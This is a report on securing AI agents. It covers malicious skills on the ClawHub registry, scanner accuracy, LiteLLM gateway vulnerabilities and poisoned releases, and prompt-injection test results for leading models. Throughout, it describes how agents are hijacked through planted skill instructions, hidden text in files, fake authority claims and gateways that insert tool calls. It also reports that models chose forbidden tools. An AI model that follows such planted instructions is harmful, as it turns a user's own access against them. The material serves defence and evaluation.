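Podala Narasimha includes a check like this for Kubernetes. The system that carries out changes refuses to let any agent delete a running program or scale it down to zero copies. The refusal applies even if an agent steals a token and goes around the gateway.

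The bank might still pay Harlow Paper twice, because it has never seen the invoice. But a receiving service's rules also apply to people who would never install a gateway. The login requirements that helped stop the hacker's agent were checks of this kind.

### How much it helps that most deployers cooperate

Harnesses, gateways and registries constrain cooperative deployers far more than hostile ones, because a criminal has a reason to avoid the checks that a company would run to make sure its invoices are paid correctly.

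Most deployed agents very likely belong to people who mean no harm, although nobody can count the agents in private harnesses. This is a good reason to use these layers against accidents. It is also some reason to use them against outsiders, because a fraudster who wants a company's money needs access to its account, and the company's own agent may be the easiest way to get it.

Many Claude Code sessions start without checks, so the reply is weaker if it assumes that cooperative people keep theirs on. Locked settings and credential isolation matter for cooperative deployers because they still work when a user is in a hurry.

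The share of agents run by cooperative operators is the wrong measure of how well these checks guard against deliberate attacks. The hacker in Unit 42's July report targeted more than 460 organizations, using both an agent and manual methods. Even if every well-run company had put a gateway in front of its own agents, those gateways would not have received any requests from the hacker's harness.

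## Do registries keep dangerous tools out?

If a registry keeps out a malicious tool, no gateway has to catch what the tool does later. ClawHub, the public registry where users of the OpenClaw agent share skills, has scanned for malicious skills since February 2026. It blocks the ones it identifies, but other malicious skills have stayed available for weeks. Its scanners also flag so many skills that users learn little from a warning.

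### ClawHub's first months

At first, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub under any unused name, and it went live immediately, according to a February 2026 guide from Team 400. An accountant who wanted help with late payers might have installed a skill without knowing who wrote it. The office agent would then have followed the skill's instructions with all the access it already had, including access to the suppliers' bank details.

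Criminals quickly began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub. On 1 February, the security company Koi reviewed all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, traced 314 malicious skills to one publisher, as it reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

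One of those skills was advertised as working with Yahoo Finance. No antivirus program flagged it, because the package contained almost no code. Its setup instructions told Windows users to download a password-protected file and run the program inside. They sent Mac users to a script that installed an infostealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Antivirus programs did recognise both downloaded programs, but neither was in the package that ClawHub hosted.

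VirusTotal therefore used a language model to analyze each skill's instructions as well as its code, and ClawHub adopted the service that month. OpenClaw said ClawHub would approve skills the model classified as benign, attach a warning to suspicious ones, block downloads of malicious ones, and rescan every active skill daily. It warned that some attacks would still get through, such as a skill with instructions in ordinary language that lead the agent to do harm.

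Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two offered help with TradingView, a service for financial traders, and sent the agent to a web page with a command that installed data-stealing malware. Even though more than 300 skills in a February campaign had used the same trick, ClawHub's audit passed one of the two and gave no verdict on the other.

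A third skill, `omnicogg`, put its malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The other two contained no conventional malware. `money-radar` gave financial advice, but always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. `letssendit` had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, which let the operator buy a new token cheaply before the agents received any. To catch skills like these, a scanner has to determine who benefits from the instructions. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

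ClawHub has kept changing its scanners. In June, it combined VirusTotal with NVIDIA's SkillSpector and its own system, ClawScan, according to ClawHub's *Security Audits*. ClawScan checks whether a skill's powers fit its stated purpose. By November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, in place of VirusTotal. Tencent had run A.I.G on more than 50,000 ClawHub skills in the spring and still found malicious ones, according to its *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

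A.I.G cannot inspect compiled Python, so for now ClawHub rejects any skill that contains it. That rule would block a skill containing the kind of compiled helper that fooled Claude Opus 5 in the simulated law office.

### How accurate the scanners are

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) is the most careful audit of ClawHub's scanners. It reports that the registry grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June. Users had not kept up with reviewing the listings, and 77.86% of those in June had neither a star nor a comment.

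The audit covered a scanner based on a language model, VirusTotal, and a static scanner, which examines a skill without running it. All three gave usable results for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, or about two in five, but all three flagged only 446.

To find out which scanners were right, two people with software security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged any skill that raised a definite concern a person should review, such as one about privacy or money, so a flag did not mean that the skill was malicious.

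| Scanner | Sensitivity: share of skills needing review that it flagged | Specificity: share of other skills that it left alone | Precision: share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

Using all three scanners together still left gaps. Among skills that none of them flagged, the reviewers thought an estimated 24.16% needed review.

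Xiong and Zhang drew the 180 skills from a pool of only 276, and these rates describe that pool. The reviewers had to judge the same files as the scanners, so the pool includes only skills whose June version matched a complete copy archived in March. It leaves out everything published or updated after that, including most of the registry's growth. The figures are therefore better evidence that the scanners miss a lot than of how much they miss across ClawHub.

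Most flags also had little effect on what users could install, because a "suspicious" label brought only a warning. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious", while VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. ClawHub may already have removed the worst skills, which would keep them out of these counts. Under the November rules in OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, if an audit returns "Review", the program prints a summary of the findings and continues the installation.

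### Why most malware warnings would be wrong

Malicious skills are a small share of the total, so most of the skills that even a fairly accurate scanner flags will be harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner performs about as well as the language model in the audit, which had 61% sensitivity and 81% specificity. It catches 61 malicious skills and misses 39. It also flags 1,881 of the 9,900 harmless skills, or 19%. Only 61 of its 1,942 flags are correct, or about 3%.

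In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

Nobody knows *p*, the share of skills that are malicious, for ClawHub. Koi's February figures put it at 12%. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%, in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, but did not have time to check every skill their scanner flagged. *ClawdPwned*, another audit of ClawHub, judged 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious, also 1.9%. A study of 98,380 skills, cited by Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Maliciousness*, ran only the most suspicious candidates and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total.

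| Share of skills that are malicious | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 1.9% | 6% |
| 12% | 30% |

The language model was much more precise in the audit, at 67%, because the reviewers were looking for something more common than malware. The published rates imply that about 39% of the pool needed review.

The calculation uses the audit's sensitivity, but a scanner may be better at spotting an infostealer than a vague privacy problem. Higher sensitivity alone would not help much. If 1% of skills were malicious, a scanner that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 19% of the rest would be right in only 5% of its flags. Reducing false alarms would help more. If the scanner wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless skills, 38% of its flags would be right, even if it still missed 39% of the malicious ones.

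People could check the 22,862 skills that the language model found suspicious. At ten minutes each, this would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of work for one person, which a large company could pay for. But new skills and updates keep arriving, and the reviewers would never see the malicious skills that the scanner had passed.

### Comparing marketplaces

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that, in data from March 2026, the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Each marketplace used different scanners, so these shares don't reliably show how much more dangerous one marketplace was than another. Even when scanners check the same skills, they rarely agree on which ones to flag. Five scanners checked 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all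 five flagged only 33.

Many of these flags are probably false because scanners usually examine a skill in isolation. An instruction to read access keys looks alarming by itself but makes sense in a project for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model read parts of the GitHub projects surrounding 2,887 skills that two scanners had both rated as serious risks. Only 15 of the skills, or 0.52%, were in projects that still looked suspicious. The check cost about a cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it regularly.

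The result is good evidence that scanners raise too many alarms, but it doesn't show that only 0.52% of flagged skills are dangerous. The model read only each project's introduction and up to three of its files, and an attacker could build a project that looks respectable. The count of 15 also leaves out most of the 121 skills that scored poorly because they had little to do with the surrounding project or because the project was new or little used. Two researchers manually inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all benign, but that is a small sample. The test also excluded ClawHub, whose skills lack a surrounding GitHub project to read.

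ClawHub does have the advantage of storing the skills itself, whereas Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly send users to GitHub. If the owner of a GitHub project changes their username, a stranger may be able to claim the old name and put something else at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven projects vulnerable to this, which together supplied 121 listed skills. They told the marketplaces and reserved the usernames so that nobody else could take them.

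Other marketplaces publish ratings that have less to do with security. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied software engineering skills in *Inside the Skill Market* and found that SkillHub scores them on practicality and innovation as well as security. SkillNet rates safety as poor, average or good, and it rated none of its skills in the study as poor. SkillsMP, the largest source in the study, provided no ratings. The same skill could easily have a warning on one of these sites and a high score on another.

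A reviewer has less to examine in the official MCP registry than in a skill marketplace, because the registry does not hold tool definitions. OpenAI and Anthropic review apps before listing them in their own directories, much as phone app stores do. This review should catch crude cases such as the fake Yahoo Finance skill, but Team 400 points out that malicious apps still get past Apple's review, which takes several days.

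### What happens to installed copies

Installing a skill copies its folder to the user's machine, and deleting the listing does not delete the copy. OpenClaw's program will not install or update to a release that ClawHub has marked as malicious, but the user has to run a separate command to remove a copy that is already installed. The rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* let ClawHub hide or revoke listings and ban publishers, but they do not cover installed copies.

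If the accountant had installed `money-radar` before ClawHub deleted it, the skill would have kept recommending whatever products the publisher chose afterward, because it fetched its product list from the publisher's website each time it ran. Forced egress could have blocked its access to that website.

Deleting the folder may not be enough either, because some of the February skills also set up a scheduled job that kept contacting the attackers' server after the user removed the skill. The user has to find and delete that job and change any passwords the attackers may have stolen.

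But the user first has to find out that the skill was malicious. OpenClaw's *Security* promises a public notice when a flaw in ClawHub's service has affected users or requires them to act. One example it gives is malicious content reaching users "because of a platform failure". It is unclear whether this includes a malicious skill that the scanners missed.

A company can build its own recall system. OpenClaw has a command that looks up ClawHub's current verdict on an installed skill, and the company could run it on every machine each night and delete any skill that fails. Recall is easier if agents can reach a tool only through a gateway, because an administrator can block the tool there for all of them at once.

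Removing a popular skill leaves many copies behind. The software vendor Rotifer found that ClawHub's most-downloaded skill, with 311,000 downloads, had carried a "suspicious" label and was no longer available. Some of those downloads were probably repeats or automated, but many users likely kept a copy.

### Reviewing only the most popular skills

A registry with few reviewers might review the most downloaded skills first. On ClawHub, reviewing the top 1% of skills (about 650) would cover 21.36% of downloads, and reviewing the top 10% (about 6,500) would cover 46.93%. This method suits MCP servers better, since a few of them account for most of the measured downloads.

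Popularity is also a poor guide to which skills are safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found critical problems in none of the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh, compared with 13.4% of all skills ever hosted on ClawHub. But they also saw malicious skills with high download counts and warned that publishers can inflate those counts. An attacker could fake popularity to win users' trust, or keep a skill's popularity just below the level that would prompt a review.

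Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP in July and August 2026, leaving out the most and least popular. On ClawHub, the share of skills with signs of malicious intent fell from 4.6% in the least-downloaded group scanned to 2.0% in the most-downloaded. On SkillsMP, which ranks skills by stars, the share showed no clear trend with popularity.

The study also measured how much damage a skill could do through the access it uses, whatever its author intended. The share of ClawHub skills carrying this risk rose with popularity, from 62.4% to 69.6%. Across both marketplaces, 1,621 skills had high or critical exposure, and 1,306 of those had no malicious or suspicious verdict. This group could include a well-meant skill that reads invoices and sends emails. A reviewer who looks only for malware would approve it, but the fraudster's hidden line in a spreadsheet might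 get the agent to email the supplier list.

Reviewers can't rely on publishers to describe that access, so they have to read each skill's instructions and code. The skill format lets authors list tools that the agent may use without asking, but only 12.7% of skills with readable settings listed any. On ClawHub, 88% of the skills that listed tools understated what their files could do. The list also doesn't restrict the skill. In at least one major agent, it only removes confirmation prompts.

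Reviewing the most popular skills first still makes sense for a public registry, because one bad update to a popular skill could reach many people. But it protects people who use less popular skills only if the agent refuses to install unreviewed skills by default. OpenClaw currently allows unreviewed skills that pass the scan, and it exempts official publishers from the check at installation. Anyone who took over an official publisher's account could exploit that exemption.

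A company can vet skills much more easily than ClawHub can, because its office agent may need only a dozen. The software skills in Cao and colleagues' sample average about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so a person can read one in a few minutes. Scripts take longer to review, and Holzbauer and colleagues found them in 44.1% of ClawHub skills. The company could put approved versions in a private registry and block installation from anywhere else. It would also have to review each update, and staff would sometimes have to wait for a skill they wanted.

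## What are the risks of routing many agents through one gateway?

Moving the bank's key from the office agent's machine to a gateway stops a hijacked agent from taking it. But if nine other teams do the same, the gateway holds ten teams' keys, and anyone who breaks into it can take them all. A crash or a mistaken rule also affects every team at once, and all ten depend on whoever makes and runs the gateway. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, is the best-documented example. In 2026 it had several serious flaws, two malicious releases and a series of outages, and its makers published detailed reports on many of them.

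### What LiteLLM does

According to Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd*, LiteLLM translates requests for over 100 AI models into a single format. Businesses use it to manage keys and costs in one place and to avoid depending on one model provider, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. It can also work as an MCP gateway.

An intruder who breaks into a gateway can also gain access to many of the systems connected to it. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, points out that one LiteLLM server may hold a key for every model provider it uses, have permissions in its operator's cloud account and connect to internal services through MCP.

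### A failed login that gave full access

Wiz found a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, in LiteLLM's MCP gateway. Callers normally identify themselves with a LiteLLM key in the request header. Because some tool servers have their own logins, LiteLLM also let callers use that header for those servers' tokens. If a token was not a valid LiteLLM key, the code could continue with an empty identity record, which contained no restrictions, instead of refusing the request. A caller could get full access to the MCP gateway by sending the single letter `x` as a token.

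An attacker could then list the gateway's tools and call them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026). If the accounts team had put `pay_supplier` behind such a gateway, a stranger could have requested payments without hijacking an agent. Limits tied to a caller's key would not have applied, but a list of registered payees at the bank would still have applied.

LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a publication date of 8 July and a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, according to the security company Corgea. CISA's notice, which the Czech site Viry.cz reproduces, lists seven flaws and cites "evidence of active exploitation".

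Wiz had recorded attackers using the flaw on its honeypots (decoy servers). In the requests Wiz published, the attackers asked which AI models were available. These requests are good evidence that attackers were looking for vulnerable gateways, but not that anyone had used the flaw to call a payment tool.

This was the third LiteLLM flaw that CISA listed in 2026. In May it listed a flaw in the code that checks keys (Paganini, 2026, *BerriAI LiteLLM*), and in June it listed one that let callers run commands on the gateway's machine.

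Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that a scan by Wiz in February found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet. Of these, 294 accepted the default key, including 191 that required no authentication. The owners of the other 103 had apparently never changed the key.

These figures don't show how many gateways were vulnerable to CVE-2026-59822. Every version available in February was older than 1.84.0, but the flaw mattered only if a gateway offered tools through MCP, and many may have handled only model requests. An internet scan also misses gateways on private networks, which an intruder might reach from another machine inside the company.

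### What intruders take

Microsoft (2026) describes a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway. The intruders probably used the flaw that CISA listed in June, in a feature for testing new MCP servers. The feature ran any command the user supplied. It required a login, but a second flaw, in a web component LiteLLM uses called Starlette, could let an outsider bypass the login.

The intruders searched the gateway's start-up settings for model providers' keys, LiteLLM's master key and its database password. They then used the password to copy records from the database, including the keys LiteLLM had issued to its users. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and gave themselves a way back in.

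Microsoft recommends giving each team its own LiteLLM key with a spending limit, and keeping the providers' keys in a managed secret store. Separate team keys limit the damage if one team leaks its key, but they help much less if an intruder can copy the whole table of keys. A secret store helps more, though the gateway still has to fetch a key to use it. Wiz recorded attackers reading LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory.

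Checks that run in the gateway can leak keys too. In March, LiteLLM reported that if a customer's own check returned the whole request, the callers' keys could end up in spending logs and traces. Anyone with access to those records could read the keys.

An intruder who controls the gateway may not need the keys. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows that a compromised gateway can insert tool calls into the agents behind it, such as Claude Code. The harness can't easily tell an inserted call from a real one, because the model's replies pass through the gateway.

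A malicious tool can also attack the gateway. Docker's MCP Gateway runs tool servers in containers, which should keep a bad server away from the rest of the machine. Each container starts from an image, a software package with descriptive labels. The flaw CVE-2026-55887 arose because the gateway put text from one of these labels into the command that started the container without checking it properly. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), the image's author could therefore add instructions to the command, access the machine's files and run code with full administrator rights.

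The user, or a catalogue the user relied on, first had to point the gateway to the malicious image. Docker has issued a fix, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026). A private registry of approved images would have made the attack much harder.

### Two malicious releases

On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. The added code collected passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software.

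LiteLLM reports that the compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives a figure of about three hours. LiteLLM's warning covers anyone who installed the package during a period of more than five hours, which is the safer assumption. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Customers who ran the official Docker image were not affected, because LiteLLM builds that image from fixed versions of its components.

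The October attack reached the Docker images as well. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that LiteLLM published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they had to cancel the key, but nobody did.

In October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave full control of all the company's code.

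LiteLLM normally required a special account tied to a device in its office to approve each release. A few days before the attack, it had relaxed that rule so that any two engineers could publish one. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. LiteLLM's own system built and signed the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have exposed the attack.

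The malicious version stayed on PyPI for just under two hours. Wiz estimated that users downloaded it about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

A company that waited a few days before installing routine updates would have avoided both releases. It can't safely wait as long to install security fixes, because attackers start exploiting new flaws as soon as the fixes appear in public code, according to Wiz.

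### One gateway or ten

Suppose ten teams can either share a gateway or run one each, and every gateway has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The expected number of affected teams is 0.1 either way, because ten separate gateways each have a 0.01 chance of a compromise that affects one team, while a shared gateway has a 0.01 chance of one that affects all ten.

With a shared gateway, the chance of losing all ten teams together is 1%. With ten gateways that fail independently, it is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. However, the company's chance of having at least one compromise rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

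Real gateways are rarely independent. The last column of the table assumes a 0.5% chance each year that a single event, such as a malicious release, hits all ten. The rest of each gateway's 1% risk is independent of the others.

| In one year | One shared gateway | Ten independent gateways | Ten gateways with half their risk in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of teams affected | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
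| Chance that at least one team is affected | 1% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5% |

Even a small shared risk adds more to the chance of losing all ten teams than the independent risks do. If the shared event had a yearly probability of only one in 10,000, it would still account for almost all of that chance.

Ten copies of LiteLLM on the same version would all have CVE-2026-59822. Using different products helps, but they may share components, such as Starlette or Anthropic's software kit for MCP. After OX Security reported a problem with the kit in April, LiteLLM explained that the kit ran whatever command a program passed to it. Wiz warns that any tool that tests an MCP server by running its start-up command has the same weakness if attackers can reach that feature. Gateways may also share an administrator's login, a secret store or a policy file.

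Staggered updates restore some independence between gateways. If one team's gateway gets each routine release a few days before the others, a malicious release will probably reach only that team's keys.

The equal 1% risk is also a simplification. Ten teams that each look after a gateway in their spare time will probably patch more slowly than one security team would, but a shared gateway is worth more effort to an attacker. Losing all ten teams' keys together could also easily cost more than ten separate incidents. The company would have to replace every key at once and might be unable to pay any supplier in the meantime, whereas if only one team loses its keys, the other nine can keep working.

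### Outages and wrong rules

Running extra copies of a gateway doesn't always prevent an outage. In September, an update to the LiteLLM gateway began passing the records of failed requests through a function that hides passwords. Because of a bug, those records roughly doubled in size with every retry. For one large customer, the model provider kept failing while a data store the gateways used was also down. One gateway process grew to use 61 gigabytes of memory. By the customer's count, the operating system killed gateway processes dozens of times, and thousands of requests failed. The copies had the same bug and faced the same conditions, so they went down together.

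In April, a brief database fault could freeze the gateway for 30 to 120 seconds. While frozen, the gateway could not answer Kubernetes' health checks, so Kubernetes killed and restarted it, which turned the brief fault into a full outage.

A gateway can stop work by wrongly refusing requests, even when it is running. On 23 February, LiteLLM refused requests for newly added Anthropic models from customers whose rules allowed any Anthropic model, because it was checking those rules against an old list of models. The problem lasted about three hours.

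A fault that doesn't block requests can last much longer. In July, LiteLLM began rearranging some Claude Code requests, which stopped Amazon's service from reusing work it had already done. Affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled, but every request still succeeded, and the fault lasted six days.

A payment policy that wrongly allowed calls would probably go unnoticed for some time, for the same reason. The accountant would hear the same day if `payments-v7` refused every supplier, but if it accepted every account number, nobody might notice until money went missing. A company can reduce this risk by testing each new rule on calls it should refuse, then trying it on one team before applying it to all ten.

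### Failing open or closed

If a check breaks, a gateway can either refuse calls until the check works again (fail closed) or let them through unchecked (fail open). LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* lets operators choose to have some checks fail open, so that the gateway logs the error and continues with the request. That seems reasonable for a check that only sorts requests by topic, but not for one that establishes who is calling. In CVE-2026-59822, an identity check failed open by accident.

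Failing closed causes very little disruption to payments. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If the office agent pays 600 invoices a year, an average of 0.6 will come up during those hours, so failing closed would delay a payment by a few hours about once every two years.

Failing open would let the same payment through unchecked. This would seldom matter if outages happened at random, because few invoices are fraudulent. But an attacker who can crash the gateway can send fraudulent payments while it is down.

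Some jobs are dangerous to stop. An agent that restarts crashed servers might be most useful during the same fault that took down the gateway. The company could let the agent keep running for an hour under the last policy that loaded correctly, limited to a short list of pre-approved actions.

People also need another way to do urgent work, or they will look for ways around a gateway that keeps stopping them. The accountant could pay an overdue bill through the bank's website, provided the agent cannot use that login.

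### What separate gateways cost

A company with ten gateways has to update ten programs and keep track of more keys. The October attack on LiteLLM began with one key that nobody had cancelled, and having more keys creates more chances to make that mistake.

Using several keys can also cause requests to fail. In February LiteLLM found this happening when it spread a conversation across several OpenAI keys. OpenAI's service encrypts parts of a conversation for the organisation that started it. If LiteLLM sent the next request with another organisation's key, the service could not decrypt those parts and rejected the request.

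Using several gateways also makes limits and logs harder to manage. Like copies of an agent, the gateways need to share their payment limits, and a failure in the shared counter could affect all of them. If a fraudster tries the same account number on five teams, each team's gateway will record only one refusal, so someone has to combine the logs to find the pattern.

Splitting the gateway by what the tools can do is probably better than splitting it by team. The company could keep `pay_supplier` and the bank's key on a small gateway with no feature for testing new servers, and use a larger one for AI models, search and email. A break-in at the larger gateway like the one Microsoft described could still expose the model keys and run up a large bill, but the intruders would not find the bank's key there. This gives much of the protection of ten gateways with only two to maintain.

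### Power for whoever runs the gateway

A gateway's operator decides which tools agents can find. A vendor that runs a gateway and also sells tools could list its own first, refuse a competitor's server or charge the competitor for access. If the vendor also stores the logs, it could stop sharing them with customers or researchers. It could do all of this without breaking into anything, because hiding tools and controlling access to logs are normal functions of a gateway.

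The usual reply is that open standards limit this power. Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, so a gateway vendor does not own the protocol its customers depend on. A company that dislikes its gateway can connect its agents to another one without rewriting its tool servers. If the gateway is open source, the company can also run its own modified copy.

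The reply is right about the message format, but much of what ties a company to a gateway is not part of that format. MCP does not require a gateway to list anyone's tools or hand over its logs. It also does not set a common format for spending rules or approval records, so a company with hundreds of rules in one vendor's format may find it expensive to leave. The company can make leaving easier by writing its rules in a widely used language such as Rego or Cedar, and by keeping its keys and logs in its own storage.

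Users of an open-source gateway can also depend on its vendor for early access to security fixes. After the October attack, LiteLLM announced that it would distribute fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. It argues that attackers with AI agents can turn a public fix into an attack before users have time to upgrade. That is a real problem, and LiteLLM promises to publish every fix eventually. Until it does, anyone without access to the private registry will run a gateway with a serious flaw that other customers have already fixed.

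## How do these checks compare with safeguards in the model?

A company that trusted the model to refuse bad payments would need no gateway, and would have no shared store of keys for an intruder to steal. Leading models now resist most of the hidden instructions that testers try on them, so this option is more reasonable than it used to be. But any given attack may still succeed, and the chance varies a great deal with the kind of attack. A gateway applies its rules the same way every time, but it can check only the calls that reach it and enforce only rules that someone can write down.

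### Written instructions and a proxy

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared written instructions with a proxy, a small gateway that hides forbidden tools and refuses calls to them. The experiment used a catalogue of 507 tools for services such as Stripe and GitHub, and 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its job. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells a data-analysis agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Other tasks name the forbidden operation, hint at it, or lead up to it with a harmless request. The model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from in each task.

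The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Written list of permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written list named every permitted tool and banned all others. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku. Even with the list in its instructions, Haiku chose a forbidden tool in 22% of tasks that included such claims.

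The range of 4% to 37% is weak evidence about the strongest models. Both ends come from small open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line. Uppala also forced the models to call a tool every time, so they could not refuse or ask a question. In a second test that allowed them to do so, Haiku with the written list made no call on 99 of 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. But with the same list it completed only 19% of 140 legitimate requests, so it may have been avoiding tools in general.

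The proxy's result of zero follows from its design, because it never showed the models a forbidden tool and would have refused a call to one. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to return a filtered list of tools on one machine with no network delay. In the second test, it refused no permitted calls.

The proxy can guarantee zero violations only for rules that can be written into it. A data-analysis agent doesn't need payment tools, and a list of permitted tools can fully express that rule. The office agent needs `pay_supplier`, so hiding the tool would stop it from doing its job. The proxy would then need rules about amounts and accounts, like those in `payments-v7`, but even those cannot express "don't pay for paper that never arrived". The guarantee also assumes that someone has labelled every tool correctly, that the agent's login token is genuine, and that the agent has no shell it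 could use to do the same thing.

### How well leading models resist attacks

A model has to refuse both harmful requests from its own user and instructions hidden by an outsider. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has results for both kinds of refusal. Fable is the same model as Mythos, with stricter filters around it. Anthropic has since released version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

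Anthropic gave the model 61 malicious prompts in Claude Code, such as requests to write malware, and ran each ten times without its production filters. The model refused 90.3% of the time, but it helped with 98.4% of a matching set of harmless or borderline requests. When it controlled a computer, it refused 85.7% of 112 harmful tasks.

For hidden instructions, the best comparison between companies comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. In the competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 competition attacks that worked well across models. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with fifteen. In Anthropic's comparison,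 the most resistant model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% success rate against it after fifteen attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the rate for the same model was 4.8% on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

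Real attackers also adapt to their target. Gray Swan imitates this with an automated attacker that practises on the test scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each. The next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 and the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

| Test | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, automated attacker | 9.26% (31 of 40 scenarios) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
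| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Controlling a computer, automated attacker | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browsing, attacks by professional testers | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The extra safeguards in the first three tests are probes, which inspect tool results for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block a tool call. This classifier falls between the two approaches because it blocks calls before they run, as a gateway does, but relies on a model's judgement.

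Anthropic regards the stronger coding attacker as much more dangerous than a real one, because criminals rarely get to practise on the victim's own set-up. That is probably right for most companies. Still, attack success rates for one model ranged from 0.07% to 57%, so no single number describes how safe it is.

OpenAI's figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared with these. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the agent's instructions. Attacks hidden in emails, files and other outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time. TechRepublic notes that these are shares of test attacks, not the chance of a breach in real use. Google has published less. In March, VentureBeat found that the Gemini 3 model card described improvements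 over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates.

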